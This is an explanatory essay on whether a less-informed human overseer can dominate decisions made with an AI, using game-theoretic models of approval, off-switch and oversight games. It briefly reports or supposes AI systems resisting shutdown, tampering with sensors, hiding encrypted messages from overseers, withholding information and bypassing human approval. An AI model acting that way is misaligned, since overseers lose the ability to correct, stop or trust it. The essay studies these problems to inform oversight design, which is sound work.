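# Can a Less-Informed Human Overseer Dominate Decisions Made Jointly with an AI System?

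## What it would mean for a less-informed human to dominate

People increasingly make decisions with AI systems that know more about the matter than they do. For example, a physician may accept or reject a diagnosis suggested by an AI system, and an engineer may merge or block code written by a language model. In such joint decisions, the action depends on what both parties do, and it is not obvious whose beliefs and interests it will reflect. Economists studied this problem between bosses and subordinates in firms years before AI safety researchers studied it between people and AI systems.

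A small example, the approval example, shows most of what is at stake. An AI system proposes an action, and a human approves or refuses it. She gains 1 if she approves a safe action, loses 9 if she approves a harmful one, and gets 0 if she refuses. Before hearing from the AI, she assigns a probability of 0.5 to the action being harmful, which is her prior. The AI knows whether the action is safe.

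Write p for her probability that the action is safe. Approval is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−9) = 10p − 9 to her, which reaches zero only at p = 0.9. So she approves only if she thinks the action at least 90% likely to be safe. At p = 0.5 approval is worth −4, and she refuses. If she knew what the AI knows, she would approve in the safe half of cases and refuse in the other half, for an average of 0.5. The AI's knowledge is therefore worth 0.5 to her, and by refusing she gets none of it. (The AI could pass it on in a single word, if she had reason to believe the word.)

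### Three senses of "dominate"

The claim that the human dominates this decision might mean that she holds formal authority, the right to make or block the final choice. It might refer to her effective influence, the degree to which the final action varies with her beliefs or information. Or it might mean that she gets the action of the full-information benchmark, the one she would choose if she knew everything the AI knows. The approval example shows why these meanings should be kept separate.

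A human who refuses on the basis of her prior has both formal authority and effective influence. If her prior probability of safety were 0.95 instead of 0.5, she would approve the action. Her decision is prior-governed, meaning that she chooses the action that is best under her prior, whatever the AI knows or says. But she falls short of the benchmark, because in the half of cases where the action is safe, she turns down something she would have wanted.

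A human who approves everything that reaches her has only formal authority. She can still block proposals, but her beliefs no longer affect what happens. If the AI sends her every proposal, good and bad, she averages −4, which is worse than never approving any.

The benchmark can also differ from the other two in the opposite direction. If the AI forwards only safe actions, the human who approves everything now averages 0.5, the best she could do, but still contributes nothing. She could even delegate, handing the decision over to that AI, and lose nothing.

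| Arrangement | Formal authority | Effective influence | Gets the benchmark action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses on her prior | Yes | Yes | Half the time | 0 |
| She approves everything; the AI proposes everything | Yes | No | Half the time | −4 |
| She approves everything; the AI proposes only safe actions | Yes | No | Always | 0.5 |
| The AI decides alone and acts only when it is safe | No | No | Always | 0.5 |

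The human behaves identically in the two middle rows, so an observer who watched only her could not tell a good arrangement from a disastrous one until something went wrong.

Economists who study organisations have long distinguished the right to decide from control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives a simple model of the gap. A principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) each try to learn the payoffs of several possible projects. The principal succeeds with probability E and picks her favourite. Otherwise she learns nothing, and if the agent has succeeded, which happens with probability e, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. The agent therefore has effective control over the decision, which Aghion and Tirole call real authority, in a share (1 − E)e of all cases, although the principal could overrule him in every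 one of them.

With E = 0.2 and e = 0.9 (illustrative figures, not the paper's), the agent gets his way in 72% of cases. Whether this hurts the principal depends on how closely his preferences match hers. If her favourite project yields her a profit of B and his yields her an expected αB, she expects EB + (1 − E)eαB before subtracting the cost of her own research. At α = 0.7 that comes to about 0.70B, so she keeps most of the profit even though she has lost control of most decisions.

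In that model, an uninformed principal rubber-stamps proposals for any α above zero. The approval example has a stricter condition. Approving a safe proposal gains 1 and approving an unsafe one loses 9, so if the AI's proposals are safe with probability q, approving all of them yields an average of 10q − 9 per proposal. This beats refusing them all only when q exceeds 0.9. If 80% of the proposals are safe, approving them all loses an average of 1 per proposal.

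AI companies now provide real examples of rubber-stamping, or something close to it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also cite Anthropic's figure that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. Under the definition used for that figure, a human supervises, corrects course and approves the outputs, but doesn't have to understand them. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless, and they are right that it has no influence on the result. The result can still be good, though, as in the third row of the table, which describes this kind of approval.

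It is harder to say how far real reviewers have moved in this direction. Some of the evidence is testimony, such as one OpenAI researcher's statement that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Bodkin and colleagues also analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found that code output rose while reviewers' comments per line fell. Comments per line are a rough proxy for understanding, but the drop fits a mechanism described by Aghion and Tirole, in which a principal with formal authority over too many decisions lacks the time to learn about each and ends up endorsing projects she would not have chosen. The volume of AI output could put a reviewer in this position well before any single piece of it is too difficult for her to understand.

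### How the question arose in AI safety

One proposal for keeping AI systems safe was to train them to take actions that a human would rate highly if given time to think. The proposal assumes that the human can tell good actions from bad ones. Taylor et al. (2016) called the difficulty with this assumption the informed oversight problem. The problem is how to train a system to take actions that are good and that its overseer can accurately assess.

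Being smarter than the system is not enough for an overseer, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Taylor et al. credit this observation to the researcher Paul Christiano. Their main example is a system that learns to write novels. It may be much less intelligent than its human judge and still plagiarise a book, rewording it enough to defeat a text search. The judge would spot the theft at once with both books side by side, but does not know which book to fetch. In a second example, a system produces pictures of cats and may be hiding encrypted messages to a third party in the lowest-order bits of the image. Without the third party's private key, no overseer has an effective way to tell whether a picture contains a message. In both cases the overseer lacks a particular fact, which more intelligence does not supply.

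The related problem of scalable oversight was originally about how to supervise a great deal of AI behaviour when human feedback is expensive, as Dario Amodei and colleagues framed it in 2016. Informed oversight concerns systems that are complex and possibly deceptive, even where feedback is cheap. The two problems have since become more similar. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were defining scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

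*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) focuses on the gap between what an AI system knows and what its human overseers know. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted future looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model then in some sense "knows" that the scene on the screen is false, while the humans watching it do not.

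Much of this research aims to improve training signals. After training, the situation is often closer to the approval example. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer is frequently one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Protocols for this kind of oversight have been proposed and have shown progress in limited experiments, but Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using one in production.

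### Signals, Bayes' rule and equilibrium

The state is whatever affects the payoffs and may be unknown to at least one party. In the approval example, the state is either "safe" or "harmful". A signal is anything a party observes whose probability depends on the state, such as a test result or a message from the AI.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the general case using a physician as the decision-maker. She has information from her training and the consultation, the AI supplies a signal based on textbooks and past records, and a decision rule maps the two to a choice. The framework also defines the choice she would make if she could observe the state directly. This benchmark is stricter than the full-information benchmark whenever the AI is unsure. Suppose the AI in the approval example has only a test that is right 95% of the time in either state. A human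 who saw the result would approve when it was "safe" and average 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 9 = 0.25, half of what she would average with perfect knowledge. If the test were right 90% of the time, the average would be exactly 0, so at these stakes she would lose nothing by ignoring it.

How much should a message move her? Bayes' rule answers this most simply in terms of odds, the ratio of one probability to another:

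odds of safe after the message = odds of safe before × P(message if safe) / P(message if harmful)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Her prior odds are 1 to 1, and approval at 90% needs odds of 9 to 1, so she needs a message at least nine times as likely from a safe case as from a harmful one. If the AI reports "safe" in every safe case and in 20% of harmful ones, the ratio is 5, her probability of safety rises to about 0.83, and she still refuses. If it reports "safe" in only 10% of harmful cases, the ratio is 10, her probability is about 0.91, and she approves, though her average gain is only 0.5 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.05. The prior matters as much as the ratio. If she had started with a 0.9 probability of harm, she would have needed a ratio of 81.

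So far we have taken the likelihood ratio as given, as we could for a thermometer. But how often an AI says "safe" in a harmful case may depend on what it is trying to achieve and how it expects the overseer to react, and her reaction depends on what she thinks its messages mean. Game theorists analyze this mutual dependence using the concept of equilibrium. An equilibrium is a strategy for each party, together with beliefs, such that neither party could do better by changing only its own strategy, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

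Suppose the AI's payoff is the same as the human's. Then in one equilibrium, the AI says "safe" exactly when the action is safe, and the human approves exactly when she hears it. If the AI instead gains 1 from every approval, whatever the state, these strategies are no longer an equilibrium, because the AI would do better to say "safe" even when the action is harmful. The human, knowing this, ignores the message and relies on her prior. Similarly, in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), if an AI's request for oversight is not a credible signal, the human acts on her prior.

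### What the answer depends on

Whether a less-informed human can dominate, in any of the senses above, turns on four features of the situation: information, authority, verifiability and interests.

"Less informed" needs a precise meaning before anyone can prove much about it. An information structure describes what each party observes about the state and what each knows of the other's observations. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, formalises what each party observes as a set of possible observations for the human, another for the AI, and the joint probability of each pair in each state. In the paper's terms, the human's observations are redundant if they add no information about the state to what the AI observes. The AI then knows everything relevant to the decision that she knows. A dashboard that draws only on logs the AI reads in full is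 redundant, even if the AI never sees the dashboard.

The strict relation is a strong assumption. In practice the human often knows something too, not least what she wants, and *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* accordingly gives private information to both sides. Where the relation does hold and the two share a payoff, Garber and colleagues prove that the better-informed party can take sole charge of the decision at no cost to either. (Their game extends the off-switch game, a model of whether an AI will let a human turn it off.)

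Authority concerns who can do what, and in what order. In the approval example, nothing happens without the human's consent. Other models let the AI act without asking, so a right to refuse gives the human little control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses an account on which an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power belongs under authority, and epistemic access covers what she knows and can find out. The other two requirements concern her own character and aims. The account doesn't include the AI's aims, which is reasonable for a tool that has none but leaves a gap for a system that might slant its reports.

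It also matters whether she can check what the AI tells her. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify immediately and without effort, from soft information, which can serve only as a suggestion. If the AI can prove that an action is safe, its motives hardly matter for that claim. If it can only assert this, in a message that takes no resources to send and binds nobody (economists call this cheap talk), she has to reason about why the AI would say it. Real checks fall between these two cases. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes them with two error rates: how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

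The remaining factor is interests. An AI's bias is the distance between the action it prefers and the action the human would prefer with the same information. Disagreement that arises only because one party knows more is not bias. Suppose the AI in the approval example weighs a harmful outcome at −1, while the human weighs it at −9. The AI favours going ahead whenever the action is at least 50% likely to be safe, whereas the human requires 90%. If the AI knows for certain whether the action is safe, the two never disagree, because both want safe actions and neither wants harmful ones. If its best evidence puts safety at 70%, it wants to proceed, but the human with the same evidence would expect to lose 2 and would refuse. The bias therefore causes disagreement only when the evidence puts safety between 50% and 90%. By contrast, an AI that gains from every approval disagrees with the human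 whenever the evidence puts safety below 90%, including when it knows for certain that the action is harmful.

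## When human and AI share a goal

An AI with no bias wants exactly what the human wants, but the two may still favour different actions because they know different things. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very simple version of this, in which only the human knows how good an action is.

A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It aims to maximise U but is unsure of U's value. The robot moves first and can take the action without asking (payoff U), switch itself off (payoff 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action (payoff U) or switches the robot off (payoff 0). Both receive the same payoff. The human knows U and, if she is rational, allows the action exactly when U is at least 0.

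Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, whereas the other two options commit the robot before anyone has consulted the human. The advantage of waiting over the better of those two options is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first term is the benefit the robot would forgo by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would do by acting without asking. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

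Suppose we swap the roles in the approval example, so that the human knows whether the action is safe and the AI gives it only a 50% chance of being safe. Acting at once is worth −4 on average, switching off 0, and waiting 0.5. Even an AI that is 95% sure the action is safe should wait. Acting at once would average 0.5, but waiting would average 0.95, because the human would stop the 5% of actions that are harmful.

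The AI accepts being switched off because it learns something about U from her decision. If lightning were to switch it off instead, with the same probability, it would learn nothing about U, and waiting could never beat the best of the other options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that a robot certain of its objective has a reason to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational.

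So the human in this game dominates in every sense, but she is also better informed than the AI. The harder case is when the AI knows things she doesn't.

### When each side has private information

Garber and colleagues keep the moves and the shared payoff, but let each side see only part of the state. In one of their examples, the File Deletion Game, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI writes code that is equally likely to be legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0, and only the AI sees which kind it has written. Not running the code yields 0, and running it yields the following:

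| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she must decide without knowing what kind of code it is. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she approves. Over all four cases, the pair's average payoff is 1.

Suppose the AI now runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code yields 3 or −1. Modern code yields 0 on version 1.0, where she refuses, and 5 on version 2.0, where she approves. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does better.

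So an AI that shares the human's goal, and knows her to be rational, still bypasses her half the time. In one case in four it runs legacy code on version 2.0, which she would have stopped if she had known what the AI knew. But asking wouldn't have prevented that loss, since on version 2.0 she approves whatever the AI proposes. All that asking would do is forfeit the gain of 3 on version 1.0. (If both of them knew everything, they would average 2, so the best available plan falls short of the full-information benchmark by 0.25.)

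In this game, each side knows something the other needs. Garber and colleagues' central result concerns the case where one party's observations are redundant given the other's. If the AI's observations are redundant, as in the original Off-Switch Game, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the AI always waits. If the human's are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never waits.

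When the human is less informed than the AI, the AI does at least as well by choosing the best action on its own information as it would by asking her. Roughly, this is because her reply can depend only on what she has observed and on factors irrelevant to the decision, and the AI already has all the information about the state that her observations contain. The result holds even if the AI doesn't know the whole state.

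The result that the AI *need* never defer does not imply that it should never defer. In the approval example, an AI that takes only safe actions on its own does no better than one that proposes only safe actions to a human who approves everything. The second arrangement keeps the human's right to block actions, but it works only if she understands that this AI proposes only safe ones.

Garber and colleagues also study a human who decides only on her own observations and infers nothing from the fact that the AI has asked. In the approval example, her decision is prior-governed, and she refuses everything. An AI with the same goal then gets 0 by asking and 0.5 by going ahead on its own when it knows the action is safe, so it has a reason, on her behalf, to bypass her. Her prior dominates only if the AI needs her permission to act, in which case it decides every case and lowers the average payoff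 by 0.5. Otherwise, the AI can act without asking, and her refusal has no effect.

### Better information, less deference

It would be natural to expect the AI to defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues give a counterexample. The operating system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, each equally likely, and the AI's code is of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
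| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first she sees only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the AI to always ask and for her to approve only on version 2.0. They average (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Then she learns to read the whole version number. If the AI still asked every time, she would now approve on 1.1 as well, and the average would rise to 7/6. The pair does better if the AI runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. She can then infer from a request that the code is type B, so she refuses on 1.0 and approves on the other two versions. The pair runs the code in every case except the one that loses 5, and averages 8/6. Her new knowledge lets them avoid that case only if she can infer the code's type from a request, which requires the AI to ask less often.

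The opposite can also happen. Garber and colleagues describe a case where better information leads the AI to wait more, and they prove that making the AI less informed can lead it to wait less. No simple rule links what either side knows to how often the AI defers. However, they show that better information for either side never lowers the payoff of a pair that plays optimally.

That guarantee no longer holds when the human ignores what the AI's behaviour implies. Giving such a human more information can lower the payoff, which could give even a well-meaning AI a reason to withhold information from her.

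Communication is similar. If the AI can report everything it has observed, there is always an optimal plan in which it leaves every decision to the human. In the File Deletion Game, one bit is enough. The AI sends "legacy" or "modern", the human approves only the two cases worth running, and the average payoff rises from 1.75 to 2. If the human can report everything instead, the AI can decide alone. The effect is hard to predict only when the channel is too narrow for a full report. Asking for permission already gives the human some information, so once the AI can also send a short message, the best plan may have it ask less often. Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, giving the AI more possible messages makes it wait for the human strictly less often. They don't claim that such games are common, and they leave open whether their examples resemble situations in practice.

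### What these results assume

The strongest assumption in these games is that the human and the AI share a payoff function. An AI that bypasses the human does so for her benefit, as that function measures it. Garber and colleagues point out that the function may not capture everything she cares about, since most ways of writing down payoffs cannot express some human preferences. She could therefore object to a plan that is optimal in the game.

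Real systems may not fit the assumption. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This looks more like the robot that takes its objective as given than an AI acting on superior knowledge of what the human wants.

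Then there is the human's rationality. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax it themselves, with a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They suppose that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and find that

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π is the probability that she lets the action through, π′ is how fast π rises with U, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her choices track her interests. The second is large when the robot is confident and she overrides it often. The paper's example of the second case is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence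 warrants produces less value.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how little human error it takes to make asking worse than acting. In an example adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI assistant named Rob considers booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, since she accepts 60% of the time and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90% sure she wants the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking is better by only 0.5.

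Now suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because the line is noisy or because she misrepresents what she wants. The value of asking becomes 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5, or 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. Garber and colleagues note that the original result also needs human feedback to be free, as Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022. In the hotel case, if asking cost more than 0.5, Rob would do better to book without asking even if Alice always answered truthfully.

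Neth argues that Rob is right not to ask only if its prior is reasonable. The Off-Switch Game was attractive because the AI would defer even if designers hadn't specified human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the AI's prior about those preferences, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. I.J. Good's theorem that free information never hurts doesn't solve this problem. Rob would be willing to listen to Alice's answer, but at an error rate of 2% its own prior would lead it to book the hotel whatever she said.

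(Neth also doubts that real AI systems would satisfy the conditions of Good's theorem, which include maximising expected utility and being certain to update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that isn't sure it will update correctly can sometimes rationally refuse free information.)

Other critics have objected to the form of the game. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues rebuilt it as a game of incomplete information, in which chance determines whether the human is rational and whether the robot is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues consider that version artificial because its irrational human minimises her own utility and its robot never learns what she prefers.

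They model the problem as a signalling game, in which an informed party sends a message and an uninformed party responds. As in the original Off-Switch Game, the human has the private information. She knows her utilities and states preferences between options, and the robot learns from these before choosing. They prove that the robot always stays under the supervision of a rational human. If she makes mistakes, it stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants, so a single best estimate of her preferences is not enough. In the variants they study, she also has no incentive to lie. They also worry that annotators producing training data often have to pick one of two answers. A person forced to choose between options she finds incomparable may choose differently on different days, which makes her look irrational to the AI and so weakens its reason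 to defer.

### Agreement through honest exchange

Garber and colleagues restrict what the parties can say to each other. If the parties shared a goal and could communicate honestly without limit, they might end up believing the same thing, and then it would no longer matter who dominates. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they start with the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for that event. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

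The approval example shows how an exchange can get them there. Both parties start at a 50% chance that the action is safe. The AI runs its 95%-accurate test, gets "safe", and raises its probability to 0.95. The human has noticed a warning sign that is three times as likely when the action is harmful, so her probability is 0.25. (Assume that, in either state, the test and the warning sign err independently.) The AI announces 0.95. The human knows that it started from even odds, so she works out that its evidence favours safety by 19 to 1. Her own evidence counts against safety by 3 to 1, so the combined odds are 19 to 3, a probability of about 0.86. She announces 0.86. The AI can then work out how strong her evidence was, and it moves to 0.86 too.

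At 0.86, approval has a negative expected value, so both now favour refusing. Her evidence changed the AI's decision even though the AI began with much better evidence. If she had noticed nothing, her estimate would have moved to 0.95 and she would have approved. In both cases, the pair chooses the best action given everything they know between them, whichever of them has the final say.

The common prior lets her turn the AI's number back into evidence. It also ensures that the same evidence leads both of them to the same conclusion. Suppose instead that the AI starts with a 0.05 probability of harm, or odds of 19 to 1 on safety, while she starts at even odds. They then share all their evidence, which is five times as likely if the action is safe as if it is harmful. Her odds on safety rise to 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83, and she refuses. The AI's rise to 95 to 1, or 0.99, and it wants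 to go ahead. They still disagree, even though each understands the other's reasoning and neither has made a mistake.

The AI's odds will stay 19 times hers however much more evidence they share, but this is harmless when the evidence is very strong. She approves once the likelihood ratio reaches 9, while the AI would approve at anything above 9/19, or about 0.47, so they want different actions only when the ratio is between those figures. Within that range, the disagreement counts as bias in the sense defined earlier, because the two prefer different actions on the same information even though they share a payoff. Aumann's theorem cannot settle it, and whoever has formal authority will decide using their own prior.

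In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) considers a common prior a very strong assumption for people working with AI systems, because it is unlikely to hold even between two people.

### How much communication agreement takes

Even with a common prior, agreement might take too long to be useful. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two parties with a common prior need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages for their estimates to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of the number of possible states. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is 1,000 messages times some constant.

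*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina et al., 2024) assumes neither a common prior nor perfect Bayesian reasoning. In its setting, a human and a model make predictions together day after day. Each side's predictions need only be calibrated, meaning that they match how often things actually happen, and remain so given what the other side has just said. On all but a fraction δ of days, the two sides' predictions then come within ε of each other after at most 2/(ε²δ) rounds of conversation, with no loss of accuracy. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 2,000 rounds, far more than anyone would sit through for one decision, but this is the worst case, and a typical conversation could be much shorter.

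The number of messages rises steeply in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), which allows any number of parties and tasks and assumes no common prior. One human and one AI working on one task with D possible states need at most on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages. The new term, D, comes from the messages needed to reach a common prior. A case described by 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion possible states, so D can be very large. For a broad class of protocols in which each message shifts beliefs only moderately, Nayebi proves that the worst case requires a number of messages at least proportional to D.

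The argument for the upper bound relies on the claim that, as long as the parties disagree, a short round of messages will always teach at least one of them something new. The pair with different priors above is a counterexample, because they have already shared everything either of them observed and still disagree. A bound like this applies only when messages can still teach at least one of the parties something.

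Nayebi's figures are far worse for parties with limited computing power, who estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. The time they need can grow exponentially with D. In one example, with a common prior, a single task and very loose standards of agreement, the formula gives a step count more than ten trillion digits long. That is an upper bound for one protocol, so it doesn't prove that the task is this hard. But Nayebi also shows that rare events can make any protocol of this sampling type take exponential time, because the parties may have to draw a great many samples before they see one. He advises seeking agreement on a small set of values and on the situations that matter most for safety.

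Agreement may also be the wrong target. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which the parties agree at once and still do badly. In a version with digits, two parties each receive a random digit and must together name the last digit of the sum. A correct answer scores slightly more when it is 0. Whatever digit a party holds, all ten answers look equally likely to it, so both immediately favour 0. Telling each other their favourite answers reveals nothing about their digits, and they are right 10% of the time. If they told each other their digits instead, they would always be right.

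In another example, the parties eventually learn what they need, but very slowly. Each receives a number between 1 and k. The two numbers are either equal or adjacent, and the parties must say which. If they only report their current best guesses, they learn little more in each round than whether someone's number is at the edge of the remaining range, and the expected number of rounds grows in proportion to k. They could instead find the answer at once by each saying whether their number is odd or even.

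Bedaywi and colleagues therefore look for good protocols directly. If some short conversation would achieve a given payoff, their algorithm can quickly find a conversation that achieves nearly as much, and its length doesn't depend on the number of possible observations. However, its length can grow exponentially with the length of the shortest conversation that achieves the given payoff. They assume that someone can specify in advance how likely each combination of observations is and what the payoff of each action would be.

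A cheap improvement is to have the parties exchange probabilities instead of recommendations. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show the difference with a yes-or-no question that depends on three hidden bits, each +1 or −1. The probability that the answer is "yes" is

0.5 + 0.20 × b₁ + 0.15 × b₁b₂ + 0.10 × b₁b₂b₃

Alice sees the first and third bits, and Bob sees the second. If the bits are +1, −1 and +1, the true probability is 0.45. If they exchange probabilities, Alice says 0.70, Bob says 0.55, and Alice then says 0.45 and correctly chooses "no". If they exchange only their preferred answers, Alice says "yes" and so does Bob. Bob would say "yes" whether his probability was 0.55 or 0.85, so Alice can't tell which bit he saw, and she sticks with "yes". In this example, exchanging only answers leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

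The same thing can happen to the human in the approval example. Suppose she has seen her warning sign and the AI says only "approve". If the AI's probability of safety is 0.91, the probability based on both their evidence is about 0.77, and she should refuse. If the AI's probability is 0.99, the combined probability is about 0.97, and she should approve. She can't tell from the recommendation alone which case she is in.

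Shi and colleagues tested the idea with language models that each saw part of a maze and had to agree on a move. Asking the models to state probabilities was often no better than having them exchange moves. In theory, this could happen because a listener cannot judge how strong the evidence is from reports that are overconfident or drift towards whatever the other party last said. When Shi and colleagues corrected the stated probabilities using the models' past record, performance improved consistently across the models they tested.

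## When a shared goal is not enough for the AI's warning to be heeded

A human who reads nothing into an AI's request for permission may refuse too much, as she does in the approval example. She may also permit too much, even when the AI shares her goal and knows about the danger. The contextual-bandit oversight game, mentioned briefly in the first section, shows how this happens. (A contextual bandit is a repeated decision problem. In each round the players face a situation, act and see the result, and their actions don't change the situations that follow.)

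In this game, the human privately knows her own values, and the AI privately knows the quality of the action it proposes. The moves come from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025). The AI either plays, which means carrying out its proposal, or asks, while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. She can stop or correct the action only if the AI asks and she oversees. Otherwise the action goes ahead, so she cannot override an AI that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model settings where forcing an intervention is too costly or infeasible. Under this rule, safety depends on the AI voluntarily submitting to oversight.

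### The warehouse robot

A warehouse robot proposes to fetch a load from a shelf at high speed. The robot knows whether the retrieval is hazardous, but the operator, who watches a dashboard, does not. Her prior probability of a hazard is 0.30. A safe retrieval is worth +430, a hazardous one is worth −840 on average, and stopping the robot is worth 0.

Those are the payoffs if the operator minds about dropped loads. A different operator might be content with the retrieval even if the load is dropped. Suppose the robot assigns a 50% probability to each kind of operator. Suppose also that each request reduces the pair's payoff by 100 because it takes time and attention, while overseeing doesn't reduce it. The robot and operator receive the same payoff, so neither has a reason to mislead the other.

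An operator who does mind expects the retrieval to be worth 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49, which is better than stopping, so she trusts the robot. She would oversee only if her probability of a hazard were above 430 / (430 + 840), or about 0.34. If she treats a request as routine, it doesn't change her estimate, and she trusts the robot whether or not it asks.

The robot knows that this retrieval is hazardous and can predict her response. The pair's payoffs are:

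| | Operator trusts | Operator oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Robot plays | −840 | −840 |
| Robot asks | −940 | −100 |

Given that the human trusts, asking would only add a penalty of 100 to the damage. So the robot plays and the load comes down, even though both wanted to avoid this and the robot knew it would happen.

The outcome is an equilibrium in the sense defined earlier, because neither the human nor the robot could have done better by changing only their own move. A request without oversight would have made things worse, and oversight without a request would have changed nothing. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the human should believe after a request that the robot never makes, so she can keep her estimate of 0.30.

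The overseer could infer the danger from the request itself. Before a safe retrieval, a robot that shares her goal has nothing to gain from asking, because a request lowers their shared payoff by 100 and might lead her to stop something useful. The robot would have reason to ask only if there were a hazard, so a request should alarm her. But she can draw this conclusion only if she knows that the robot shares her goal, has information about hazards, and doesn't ask by habit. If the interface shows every request as the same grey box, she has little reason to believe that the robot doesn't ask by habit.

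### What an understood request is worth

Suppose instead that both know the robot asks only when the retrieval is hazardous. When it asks, the operator learns that there is a hazard, and she stops the robot if she minds the hazard. This is the best the pair can do if they choose their strategies together, provided that the benefit of asking outweighs its drawbacks.

Whether it is depends on b, the robot's probability that the operator minds. Once the robot knows of a hazard, a request costs 100 for certain and saves 840 with probability b. It is worth making when b exceeds 100/840, or about 0.12. The operator's prior of a hazard doesn't appear in this threshold, because the request replaces that prior with certainty. The prior affects only how often the rule is useful. Averaged over all retrievals, the gain over never asking is

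0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

If hazards occurred in only 5% of retrievals, the gain would fall to 16, but the robot should still ask about each one.

The best joint plan can still harm the operator. If b, the probability that the operator minds the hazard, were 0.10, a request would prevent an average loss of 84 but cause a loss of 100, so a robot that knew about the hazard would go ahead without making one. An operator who did mind would then lose 840, even though the plan is optimal for the pair on average.

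The two thresholds define what the game's author calls a slab of avoidable harm. In this region, b is above 0.12, so a request would be worth making if it were understood. But the operator's probability of a hazard is at most 0.34, so she trusts on the basis of her prior alone, and the robot's knowledge of the danger has no effect on the action. Costly oversight makes the region taller. If overseeing cost 40, she would trust up to a probability of about 0.37.

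Oddly, more danger can improve the outcome. At a 30% rate of hazards, an operator who minds averages 49 in the slab. At 35%, she expects to lose from an average retrieval, so she stops the robot whenever it asks. The robot can rely on this, so it asks exactly when there is a hazard. Her average rises to 0.65 × 430 − 0.35 × 100 = 244.5, even though she still infers nothing from the requests.

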